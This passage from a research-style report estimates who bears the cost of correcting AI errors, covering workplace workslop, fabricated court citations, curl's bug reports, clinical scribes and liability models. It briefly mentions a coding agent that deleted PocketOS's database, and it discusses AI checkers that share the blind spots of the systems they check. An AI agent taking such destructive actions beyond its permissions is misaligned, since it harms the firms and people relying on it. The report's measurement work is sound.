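Either way, the 20-minute estimate presumably rests on respondents' guesses about work that nobody did, so it is weaker evidence than the two-hour estimate. It still better shows how much time AI adds than a figure calculated as if colleagues never sent each other bad work before AI.

### What the senders save

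The survey's cost estimate also leaves out good AI work and the time senders save. Collins suggests asking about both, and later surveys have begun to do so.

Between September 2025 and March 2026, BetterUp and Stanford surveyed nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to BetterUp's *Workslop*, 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month, and employees still spent roughly two hours fixing unhelpful AI output. But 84% of leaders said AI saved them time, 6.5 hours a week on average. That is several times what the American recipients lost to workslop, though leaders may have more to gain from AI than their employees do, and more reason to believe it helps.

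Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, asked staff at one software firm, JetBrains, about time both saved and lost through AI. Technical staff who used the company's coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours a week. Of the 299 employees who answered a separate question, 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. The 10-hour figure does not subtract this time, because each person reported only the time their own tool had saved or lost them.

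Recipients in the JetBrains survey reported spending about seven hours a month on suspected AI material, twice the figure in the American survey. But the JetBrains question covered good material as well as bad, and some of it would have taken time to read no matter who wrote it. By these answers, AI saves the company far more time than recipients lose. However, JetBrains sells AI coding tools, and time saved is as hard to recall accurately as time lost. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster.

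The burden is also uneven at JetBrains, where 73% of team leads had handled poor AI-written work, compared with 50% of other staff. Team leads reported no greater benefit from AI than other staff did.

### Why the employer may not see it

The employer pays both the sender and the recipient, so it bears the cost of workslop. It could act to reduce workslop but often lacks the information to do so.

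JetBrains has unusually good records of how its engineers use AI. In less than six weeks, its systems logged 3.1 million calls to coding agents by 406 engineers, including the time, model and amount of text processed for each. But to find out how much extra work AI-written material caused the people who received it, the company had to ask them in an anonymous survey. An ordinary firm has even less information. When a report arrives on Tuesday instead of Friday, the firm notices the apparent time saving but can't distinguish the two hours the recipient lost from a normal afternoon's work.

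Some employers make this worse by rewarding AI use itself. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets for AI. In the BetterUp survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged AI use without explaining how or why. Liebscher and colleagues found that people in organisations that encourage AI use were more likely to send workslop. An employer that orders its staff to use AI is as much the deployer as the employee who types the prompt.

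In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees an open question about good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI. Without being prompted about lost time, 187 people (18.9% of the answers) described work shifting to the reader. One objected to a coworker who "makes me do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another complained about AI-written documents that arrive with a request to verify them, as if the sender were "subcontracting the work to ME". These answers show that the complaint is common at Microsoft, but they don't measure how often it happens.

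Such complaints don't easily reach the people who set the rules. Telling a colleague that their work is hollow is awkward, and some of the American respondents spent time worrying about how to do it. Bosses seem to act when they receive such work themselves. Tangermann describes the head of a recruiting company who was inundated with AI-written messages from employees and banned them for internal communication. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, about unreviewed AI output being passed to coworkers.

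A ban also stops useful messages. Choudhuri and colleagues prefer a short summary, attached to the work, that lists who is accountable, what AI contributed, what the sender checked and which questions remain open. The recipient would then not have to recheck what the sender had already checked. But they suggest that AI could draft the summary for the sender to confirm, and a sender who doesn't read the report may not read the summary either. Being honest would also hurt senders whose managers react like the supervisors in the trust experiments. A simpler rule would let recipients return unread any document that its sender can't explain, which would send the extra work back to the sender and make the lost time visible to the employer.

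### Logs and randomised trials

A trial that gives AI to some individuals but not to their teammates can miss the extra work it creates for recipients. Those without the tool still receive their colleagues' AI-written work, so the extra work falls partly on the comparison group and makes the tool look better than it is. Randomising whole teams largely avoids this.

The largest field experiment in offices covered more than 7,000 employees at 66 companies that were trying Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email and documents. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that workers changed habits they could alter alone more than habits that required coordination with colleagues. The researchers had no clear measure of productivity. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, reports minimal effects even in teams where more coworkers had access. These results are some evidence against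 a large hidden burden on colleagues, but the tool was an early one based on GPT-4, and people who barely change how they work with others can't send them much poor AI-written work.

In early 2026, *Too Late to Prune* (2026) randomised AI access by team among 444 students in 148 teams at a Chinese university. Experts scored the teams' ideas, mainly for creativity and feasibility. The scores can show whether a team did better with AI, but not how long its members spent repairing each other's contributions. The JetBrains study comes closest to logging this work because it follows the same engineers' AI use and code week by week. However, its only figure for the time recipients spend comes from the survey.

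## What the cases share and where they differ

When a colleague sends poor AI-written work, the employer loses its own money. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the loss falls on an opponent who never dealt with the chatbot. The cases also differ in who can turn the work away and how well anyone has timed it:

| Case | Who chose the AI | Who gains | Who checks | Can the checker refuse? | Contract between chooser and checker | Can the checker recover the cost? | Time data |
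|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies to patients | Health system | Clinicians, if the draft is good | Clinicians | The draft, but not the message | Usually employment | No | Good: timed logs, one randomised trial |
| Chatbot answers patients bring | Patient | Patient | Doctor | No | None that covers this work | Rarely | Poor: recollections |
| Fabricated citations (opponent) | Other side | Other side | Opposing lawyer | No | None | Sometimes, by cost order | Fair: billed hours in a few cases |
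| Fabricated citations (court) | One party | That party | Judge and clerks | No | None | Only through fines | None |
| Support agents' errors | Company | Company | Its staff, and customers | Staff cannot, customers can leave | Employment or a sale | Customers may get refunds, but not for their time | Poor: one trial timed chats, not work |
| False reports to curl | A stranger | The stranger, if a reward follows | curl's developers | Yes, at some risk to users | None | No | Fair: public counts, estimated hours |
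| Poor work from colleagues | Colleague or employer | Sender | Recipient | Seldom, unless the employer allows it | Same employer | The employer already pays | Poor: survey answers |

The companies that build the models hardly appear in the table. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of responsibility in systems of AI agents, suggests why: whoever keeps responsibility for the outcome, usually the customer firm, also keeps the work of supervising the agent.

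### Where the cost travels furthest

The cost of correcting AI errors shifts furthest from the sender when the output is quick to produce, the recipient has a duty to respond, and the two share no employer or contract. A chatbot-written brief from a self-represented litigant, which takes minutes to produce, meets all three conditions, and the opponent nearly always bears the cost.

A link between sender and recipient helps only if it pays for the recipient's time or gives someone the power to stop the sender. A health system, for example, can drop a bad drafting tool. An airline's contract with its customers doesn't pay them for months of emails about a chatbot's mistake.

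The recipient also has to know whom to hold responsible. A lawyer signs a brief, so the judge knows whom to sanction, while a banned curl reporter can return under a new name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can hold an actor responsible for a harm without tracing the harm to them. Tracing is harder when an AI agent acts, because several parties may have contributed. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the agent, an access key with excessive permissions and the host's backup design all contributed.

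*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI-written university study materials, distinguishes how much checking the output needs from who has to do it. Unchecked material burdens weaker students most, because they are least able to tell good material from bad. In court, it burdens opponents without a lawyer most, for the same reason.

These seven cases were chosen because someone had documented them, so the pattern needs testing in others. If it holds, journal reviewers should lose less time to AI errors than teachers, because reviewers can decline a manuscript while teachers have to mark what their students hand in.

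### The freedom to refuse

Judges have to decide the cases before them, and doctors can't ignore a patient who wants to stop treatment because of a chatbot. curl's developers have more choice, though less than it seems. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *ignore the slop* that no law makes an open-source project fix its flaws. But ignoring reports would leave users exposed and damage curl's reputation, and some of the developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Dismissing every minor flaw wouldn't work either. Stenberg explains that the international catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to list a real flaw, someone else will.

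curl has therefore changed its terms instead. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the July pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while". In October the project also cut the number of code changes a contributor can have awaiting review to two, whether or not they use AI, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth was freer to turn work away. For more than fifty years he welcomed reports of errors in his books. In *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), he announced that he would not look at any report about a book sent after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for that book. Language models had made his readers so productive that he couldn't keep up. Most of the recent reports he sampled were repeats, so his problem is mainly duplication rather than false claims.

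How free a recipient is to refuse reports depends on what happens if a true one has to wait. Knuth can stop because an error left in a book for a few more months does little harm, but attackers may get in if a report of a security flaw goes unread. Employers can be stricter, since a colleague who gets a report back unread can usually fix it and send it again.

A duty to check also doesn't guarantee good checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) ranks fields by how far checking has eroded. It puts medicine in the least eroded group, because patients' safety is at stake, and law in the next, because sanctions make lawyers check. Both placements are too optimistic. Doctors in the simulated inbox missed most of the errors, and the number of US decisions on lawyers' AI errors rose again in 2026.

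### A model of unchecked work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents do a growing share of the work and people have limited time to check it. Firms use agents for a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage. People check a task when checking costs less than the budget for it. The "measurability gap" is Δm = m_A − m_H, where m_A is the share of all tasks that agents can do cheaply and m_H is the share that people can afford to check.

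In the model, checking costs more when the checker's wage is higher or mistakes take longer to appear, and less when the checker has more experience. A programming error can appear in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to show. More computing power makes automation cheaper, but experience builds slowly and may even shrink, because agents take over the junior work that trains future checkers. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* cites research from the paper in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs fell by about 16%.

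Catalini and colleagues call the resulting loss a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks finished:

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L_a | The amount of work agents do | 1,000 hours' worth |
| s_v | The share of that work people can afford to check | 0.6 |
| τ (tau) | Alignment: how closely the agents' work follows what people wanted, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
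| X_A | Unchecked work that fails its purpose | 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 hours' worth |

For the cases here, 1 − τ is easiest to read as the share of unchecked work that is wrong, although in the model it represents a broader drift from human intent.

The gap can understate the amount of unchecked work. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and 36% are in both groups. That leaves 24% of tasks that agents can cheaply do but nobody can afford to check. The gap is only ten percentage points because it also subtracts the 14% that people can afford to check but agents can't cheaply do. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and treat the unchecked tasks as the source of the risk.

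Firms in the model decide how much to check by weighing the cost of checking against the part of the loss they will have to pay themselves. Suppose a lawyer needs 30 minutes to check a brief, one brief in ten contains a fabrication, and each fabrication takes the opponent and the court 20 hours to deal with. Skipping the check saves the lawyer half an hour but takes up an average of two hours of other people's time. Checking is worthwhile for the lawyer only if they expect to bear more than a quarter of that loss. Only about a quarter of the known US cases involving lawyers led to a recorded payment, and many fabrications are never discovered, so a lawyer who thinks only of money may well expect to bear less.

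### Which cases fit

The false reports that curl received in 2025 fit the model best. Someone who couldn't read curl's code would have had to pay an expert to check a report worth a few dollars to them on average, and they lost almost nothing by sending it unchecked.

Fabricated citations fit the model less well, because the lawyer who files them can quickly look up each case. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification", and their own examples are protein structures and mathematical proofs. Some lawyers skip the check because they expect to lose little by skipping it. Others, like the lawyer in *Noland*, don't know that AI invents cases, whereas the firms in the model know how likely errors are.

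The errors that clinicians overlook in AI drafts are close to what the formula counts, because the draft passes for good work and may harm a patient later. Errors by support agents and poor work between colleagues fit the formula least well, because the employer pays for most of the cleanup. The exception is the time customers lose. The model assumes that employers take their cleanup costs into account, but they often can't see them.

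The formula also leaves out most of the work that these cases document, because it counts only output that nobody checks. If the airline's lawyers in *Mata* had found every fake citation before anyone relied on it, X_A would have been zero for that brief, however long the search took. In the model, the firm that uses the agent bears the burden of checking, but in the court, curl and doctor's office cases that burden falls on someone else.

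### AI debt

*AI Debt* covers this missing part. It defines AI debt as the accumulated obligation to correct AI output that people produced faster than they checked it, an obligation that often falls to someone other than the debtor. In Hannah Payne's case, the prosecutor took on the debt by filing citations she hadn't checked. The principal was the time needed to look them up. Interest built up as extra work once the trial judge had adopted the citations, and the state supreme court, Payne's lawyers and the trial judge have been doing that work.

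AI debt is only partly like a loan. Unlike a lender, who agrees to lend and knows the amount, Payne's lawyers agreed to nothing. Some AI debt also never has to be repaid, because nobody needs to repair a report that nobody reads. Catalini uses the same metaphor in his interview with Murray, calling hidden risk "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes". He is describing how much risk builds up across the economy, while *AI Debt* focuses more on who repays the debt. Its proposed remedies include rights for recipients, which would matter most in the cases in the table where the checker can't refuse.

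Both are frameworks rather than measurements. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the quantities in their model from data, and the gap widens largely because they assume that computing power keeps growing while human experience doesn't. They also describe what could narrow it, including better monitoring tools, simulated practice for checkers, and agents that switch to cautious behaviour when supervision fails.

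### Whether cheaper checking closes the gap

AI can do some of the checking too. In the model, the cost of an AI check falls as computing power grows, until it is far below the cost of a person's time. But Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same design or training as the system it checks may accept the same plausible mistakes. They represent this risk as a multiplier on how fast alignment decays, which they assume is much larger than one. Firms would then record more work as checked while its quality fell.

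The multiplier probably depends on what the checker can consult. A model that checks from memory whether a court case exists may repeat the invention, but opening the decision gives it independent evidence. That is why GPT-5 did so well on altered quotations in the Princeton test. Stenberg says AI-assisted security reports now often come with good demonstrations of the flaw. A developer can run one and see whether the problem occurs.

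*The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all of a tool's output when it gave no sign of its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut that share to 49%. Having it check its own work as well cut the share to 44%, but the tool took 2.3 times as long, and only this set-up exceeded the study's error limit. That could happen if the tool had the same blind spots when checking its work as when producing it, though the study doesn't establish that this was the cause.

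Automated checking can also create work for people. curl's developers had to assess every finding from Anthropic's scanner, although most turned out to be ordinary bugs. Some suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the findings arrived, 11 bugs were still waiting, and Stenberg thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

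*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that automated checking always leads back to a person, because whoever answers for the result has to verify the check. Errors can also increase even when accuracy improves. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The remaining errors are harder to catch, since people tend to miss rare ones. These are good reasons to expect human checking to continue, although the person responsible could check a sample instead of everything.

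Quick checks would help most if senders ran them. Suppose the lawyer in the earlier example has software that takes a minute to run, requires another five minutes to look up false alarms, and catches four fabrications in five. Those six minutes save other people an average of 96 minutes, so checking is worth the lawyer's time once the lawyer expects to bear about 6% of the loss, instead of 25%. The opponent and the court would still lose an average of 24 minutes per brief to fabrications that the software misses.

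## How to measure cleanup costs

The lawyer's half hour and the opponent's 20 hours in that example were assumptions. To get real figures, a deployer has to add up four costs and subtract what the same work would have cost without AI:

Cleanup cost = (outputs × checking time × wage) + (errors caught × rework time × wage) + cost of undoing consequences + (missed errors × expected harm) − the same sum without AI

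In symbols, C = N·t_c·w + K·t_r·w + U + M·h − C₀.

| Symbol | Meaning | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Outputs that somebody checks | System records |
| t_c | Average checking time per output | System logs, time diaries |
| K | Errors that checkers catch | Corrections, support tickets |
| t_r | Average time to correct or redo an output | Ticket times, time diaries |
| w | Hourly wage of the person doing the work | Payroll |
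| U | Cost of undoing consequences | Refund records, invoices |
| M | Missed errors | Samples re-examined by experts, planted errors |
| h | Average harm from a missed error | Claims, complaints, expert judgement |
| C₀ | The same sum without AI | Staggered rollout |

Wages differ between groups of staff, so an employer should calculate cleanup costs separately for each group. The total can be negative if AI prevents more errors than it makes. The total excludes the time AI saves its user, which the deployer has to weigh against it afterwards.

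### Checking time

Clinical note-taking shows how hard cleanup costs are to measure. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then checks. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI that helps write clinical records and found measures of editing burden "uncommon". It cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

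The largest set of live data comes from a Swedish healthcare provider. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between a clinician's first and last edit to each note. The median was 93 seconds and the mean 226. A deployer estimating total editing time needs the mean, because a few very long edits account for much of the work. For these notes, the median would give about 6,100 hours and the mean about 14,800. But the mean also includes idle time, such as when a clinician left a note open to see another patient.

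The scribe produced another 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Sanmark and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians had accepted them, corrected them later in the record system or thrown them away. Counting these notes as zero seconds lowers the median to about 20 seconds. Neither figure includes reading before the first edit, so a clinician who carefully reads a perfect draft appears to have spent no time on it.

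Other logs can miscount the time clinicians spend reading. Epic's software stops counting after five seconds without mouse or keyboard activity, according to *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*. A clinician can read about 20 words in that time, so longer silent reading may go uncounted. The method in *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* excludes only pauses longer than five minutes, so it counts that reading but can also count a short phone call. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* describes a controlled trial in which review burden was a main outcome, but the researchers left out the time after the last keystroke, when a clinician might be reading the note through.

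A narrow definition of "documentation time" can leave out the time spent checking the AI's draft. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine family doctors in simulated visits for *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. Documentation time fell by 69% with an AI scribe, from 329 seconds to 100, but the researchers counted only typing, writing and pasting. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note, which includes reviewing the draft, rose from 155 seconds to 209, though in so small a study that rise could be due to chance. Total visit time showed no clear difference, so the 69% is a poor measure of how much time the doctors gained.

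Work can also move outside the hours that researchers measure. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that the use of AI scribes in an emergency department was associated with 72.6 seconds less documentation per patient during the shift and 9.1 seconds more after it. Most of the saving remained after counting the extra time, but an evaluation that covered only the shift would have overstated it.

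Time diaries, in which people write down what they did and for how long, can cover reading, phone calls and unpaid evening work, but their accuracy depends on people's sense of time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) notes that the developers who wrongly believed AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points. Sanmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which clinicians overestimated their documentation time, often by as much as double. A practical compromise is to keep logs for everyone and have observers time a small sample of staff for a week. If the observed staff take three minutes for every two in the log, the deployer can increase everyone else's logged time by half.

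Some researchers count changed words instead. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that doctors added a median of 50 words to each AI note and deleted none. Changed words are easy to count, but like the editing load of a patient message, they leave out the time spent reading. The researchers estimated that time from an average reading speed, at about 45 seconds a note, so the estimate would be the same whether or not anyone read the notes.

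### Rework and undoing

Rework can mean changing one number or starting again. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when workers hand tasks to AI, represents the amount of rework with a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means redoing the whole task.

Lijo shows how much rework time matters, using GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5's work beats the expert's in 39% of comparisons. If the expert has to redo the other 61% from scratch, using GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times as fast. If repairs took no time, it would be 3.56 times as fast. A deployer who assumes a rework time can get any speedup between these two, so it is better to time a sample of actual repairs.

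The costs of undoing an error's consequences are easier to find, since refunds and recovery work usually leave invoices or other records. But a few large incidents can make up most of the total. PocketOS would have found almost no such costs if it had measured them in the months before a coding agent deleted its database.

### Missed errors

One way to count missed errors is to have experts re-examine a random sample of finished work. Lijo recommends doing this for work with and without AI, and not telling the experts which is which. Biro et al. (2025) found 127 errors in 44 AI-drafted clinical notes. Omissions were the most common kind, and 31 of the notes had at least one error. These figures cover drafts that no clinician had checked yet, so they don't measure how many errors clinicians miss.

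Experts miss errors too, and they disagree, as the Mayo Clinic's raters did about which replies were correct. Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. If experts find no errors in n outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). So 100 clean outputs are consistent with an error rate of about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.5% requires about 600 clean outputs.

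Another way is to plant known errors and see how many the checkers catch. Airport security does this by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected images. If checkers catch a share s of the planted errors and K real ones, the estimated number of missed errors is M = K(1 − s)/s. For example, a team that catches 80% of the planted errors and 200 real ones has probably missed about 50.

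This works only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the same team catches only 60% of real errors, it has missed about 133 of them. At the airport, screeners judged that 34% of the projected images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Planting errors also changes how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. People miss targets more often when they are rare, but the students missed fewer when the researchers mixed in extra Ts and pointed them out afterwards. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. A company that plants errors to test its checkers may therefore improve their checking during the test and underestimate how much they normally miss.

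Good tests plant omissions as well as false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. Seven of the errors escaped every system, and all seven were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. Tests should also include errors that a reader can find only by checking the evidence, as three of the eight errors in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) were. A hospital or law firm that runs such tests also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they reach a patient or a judge.

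The harm from each missed error is often the hardest part to estimate. Lijo suggests calculating how much harm would cancel out the time saved, by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra missed errors per task. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. In a trial with management consultants, those who used GPT-4 with some training finished a task chosen to be unsuitable for AI 11.5 minutes faster, but got it wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to deal with.

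### The comparison without AI

The simplest comparison is between people's work before and after they get the tool, but other things change in the meantime. Comparing AI work with other work from the same period can also mislead, because people choose when to use AI. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that clinicians in one emergency department network spent 22 seconds less editing each AI-assisted note than other notes. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared 164 clinicians' AI notes with the same clinicians' conventional ones.

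A staggered rollout is usually better. The employer gives everyone the tool in random order, then compares the work of those who have it with that of those still waiting. This suits organisations that can't train everyone at once, which is why the University of Wisconsin's health system chose it, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a 24-week trial of this kind with 66 clinicians, in which an AI scribe cut documentation time by about 22 minutes a day.

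If work passes between colleagues, the employer should randomise whole teams. The comparison also ends once everyone has the tool, which may happen before slower harms appear.

Without randomisation, researchers can compare the change among people who adopted a tool with the change among those who didn't. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes such a study of 8,581 clinicians. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopting an AI scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Some work may have moved to other parts of the system, although the difference between the two figures is within the margin of error. Adopters may also have been improving faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

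Measurements should compare the AI tool with whatever the organisation would otherwise have used. In a pilot in one emergency department, doctors spent 4.3 minutes per adult patient in the notes section with an AI scribe, against 1.8 minutes with a human one. That result would be very useful to a hospital planning to replace its human scribes, but of little use to one without any.

### People outside the organisation

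An employer can log the time its own staff spend on AI errors, but not the time those errors take from an opposing lawyer or a customer on hold. Each available source covers part of the loss.

Fee applications are the most detailed source, because lawyers who want repayment have to list their hours. But the applications leave out errors that no opponent claimed for and, as in *Williams*, can include work that the opponent would have done anyway.

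Tags on support tickets and patient messages cover many more cases. A support worker could tick a box when a customer calls about something an AI agent said, and the ticket system already records how long the call takes. But staff forget to tick boxes, and they may not know AI was involved. Someone should reread a random sample of untagged tickets to estimate how many needed a tag.

Surveys can reach people who gave up without complaining. A company could pick 200 of its AI agent's conversations at random and ask those customers a week later what they did next and how long it took. Asking about one recent conversation also avoids relying on people's memory of a whole month, as the workslop estimate did. Customers with a grievance may be more likely to reply, and customers who still believe a wrong answer will report no problem, so an expert should also check the same 200 conversations for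 errors.

Incident registers record what went wrong and who dealt with it. *AI Debt* recommends that organisations keep registers of the corrections they owe, and O'Kane and colleagues advise clinics to log errors that clinicians missed in review. Public registers such as Charlotin's database can include harm to outsiders, but they count known errors and not correct outputs, so they can't give an error rate. They would be more useful for measuring costs if each entry also recorded the hours people spent on the error.

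### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent closes 6,000 customer contacts a month and saves the company $7 on each, or $42,000 in total. It gets 5% of them, or 300, wrong. Each error costs the company $20 in staff time ($6,000 in total), and one in three also costs someone outside the company $90 ($9,000 in total). The company gains $36,000 a month, but the net gain is only $27,000 when the costs to people outside it are included.

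Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Company's gain | Everyone's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36,000 | $27,000 |
| The agent saves $3.50 per contact | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| The error rate is 10% | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Each error costs the company $40 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| Two errors in three cost an outsider $90 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| One error in three costs an outsider $270 | $36,000 | $9,000 |
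| Staff check every contact for two minutes at $30 an hour | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| People would have got 2% of the contacts wrong, at the same cost per error | $38,400 | $33,000 |

The saving per contact matters most, since halving it removes $21,000 from both totals, but the company can check that saving against its own wage bill. The error rate matters second most, since doubling it costs the company $6,000 and everyone together $15,000.

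The outsiders' loss is the input most likely to be badly wrong. The company could underestimate it by a factor of three without affecting its own gain. Rare, serious losses are even harder to measure. If one error in a hundred also cost a customer $5,000, three customers a month would lose a total of $15,000, more than half of everyone's combined gain. A survey of 200 conversations would probably miss all three.

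The two-minute check costs $6,000, as much as all the staff time spent on errors in the original example. That calculation assumes the check finds nothing new. In practice it would catch some errors before they reached customers, and might pay for itself.

### Mistakes that distort the total

Cleanup costs are easy to count twice. Lijo admits doing this in an earlier proposal, which added the cost of redoing failed work to completion times that already included the rework. If the company in the example compensates a customer $90 for a $90 loss, the loss moves from the customer to the company, and counting it for both would double it. Similarly, a company that subtracts repeat calls from the agent's savings should not count those calls again as rework.

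Wages can badly understate the value of lost time. Ten minutes of a doctor's time might cost a clinic $25, but if the clinic is full, the real loss may be another patient's appointment. Similarly, a judge's salary doesn't account for Hannah Payne's wait for a new ruling. A deployer should report the number of delayed patients or cases separately. If it can put a price on a delay, it should use that price instead of the wages for those hours, since adding both would count the same time twice.

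The worst mistake is to treat a fall in correction time as success, because people may have stopped checking, as in the clinician's inbox. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, found that respondents checked about 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and that those who trusted AI more checked less thoroughly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

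Lijo measured how much work misplaced trust can create, using an AI model as the checker. The model reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. Based on the times he had set, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of work for other people. People may behave differently from the model, but anyone who logged only the checker's time would have seen only the 21-minute saving.

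## How to charge the cost to the decision to deploy

At its 5% error rate, the AI support agent in the invented example makes money for the company and leaves everyone better off in total. A worse agent could still make money for the company while costing customers more than the company gains. If e is the share of the 6,000 monthly contacts that the agent gets wrong, then:

Company's gain = $42,000 − $120,000e

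Everyone's gain = $42,000 − $300,000e

If every contact went wrong, correcting the errors would cost the company $120,000 in staff time, at $20 each. Outsiders' losses would raise the total to $300,000, because one error in three costs someone outside the company $90, an average of $30 per error. The company breaks even at an error rate of 35%, but including outsiders' losses lowers the break-even rate to 14%.

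| Error rate | Company's gain | Outsiders' loss | Everyone's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $36,000 | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| 14% | $25,200 | $25,200 | $0 |
| 20% | $18,000 | $36,000 | −$18,000 |
| 35% | $0 | $63,000 | −$63,000 |

At error rates between 14% and 35%, a company that looks only at its own accounts will run the agent even though the combined result for everyone is a loss. Charging the company $30 per error, the expected cost to people outside it, prevents this. The company's gain is then $42,000 − $120,000e − $180,000e, where e is the error rate. This equals the combined gain for everyone, so the company drops the agent once the error rate passes 14%. The company makes the same decision whether the money goes to the customers or to a public fund, though the difference matters to the customers.

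The charge also affects how carefully a company runs a good agent. The two-minute check costs as much as all the staff time spent on errors, so without the charge it would have to catch every error to break even. With the charge, each error caught saves the company $50 instead of $20, so the check breaks even if it catches 40% of them.

The right charge depends on how many errors come to light. If only one in three does, the charge has to be $90 per known error to average $30 across all errors. The charge should also apply to human errors. Suppose the staff the agent replaces got 2% of contacts wrong, at the same cost per error. Everyone together would then gain from any agent with an error rate below 16%, but a company charged only for its AI's errors would abandon the agent at 14.8%.

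### Liability for the deployer or the developer

Courts can impose a charge like this by making someone pay for the harm an AI error causes. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use a mathematical model to examine whether the operator (the deployer) or the developer should pay.

The operator is an expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, who can take a safe course worth nothing extra or a risky one worth V. With probability q, the risky course turns out badly, which causes harm H to a third party and damages the expert's reputation by d. Before choosing, the expert can buy a recommendation from an AI system. With probability ρ (rho), the AI has sound information and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates and is right half the time, so overall it is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The expert can pay k to check the recommendation,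 which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can pay to raise ρ, but customers can't see whether it has done so.

For one of their graphs, De Chiara and colleagues set V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, k = 0.2 and m = 0.8. If the operator is liable, an expert who takes the risky course on the AI's recommendation gains 4 if it goes well and loses 20 if it goes badly (4 − 20 − 4). The expert then does best to ignore the AI if ρ is below about 0.14, check its advice if ρ is between 0.14 and 0.89, and trust it without checking if ρ is higher, where the AI is right about 95% of the time.

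If the developer is liable, the expert still gains 4 when things go well and breaks even when they go badly (4 − 4). Checking therefore has no value to the expert, who takes the risky course whenever the AI recommends it, however unreliable the AI is.

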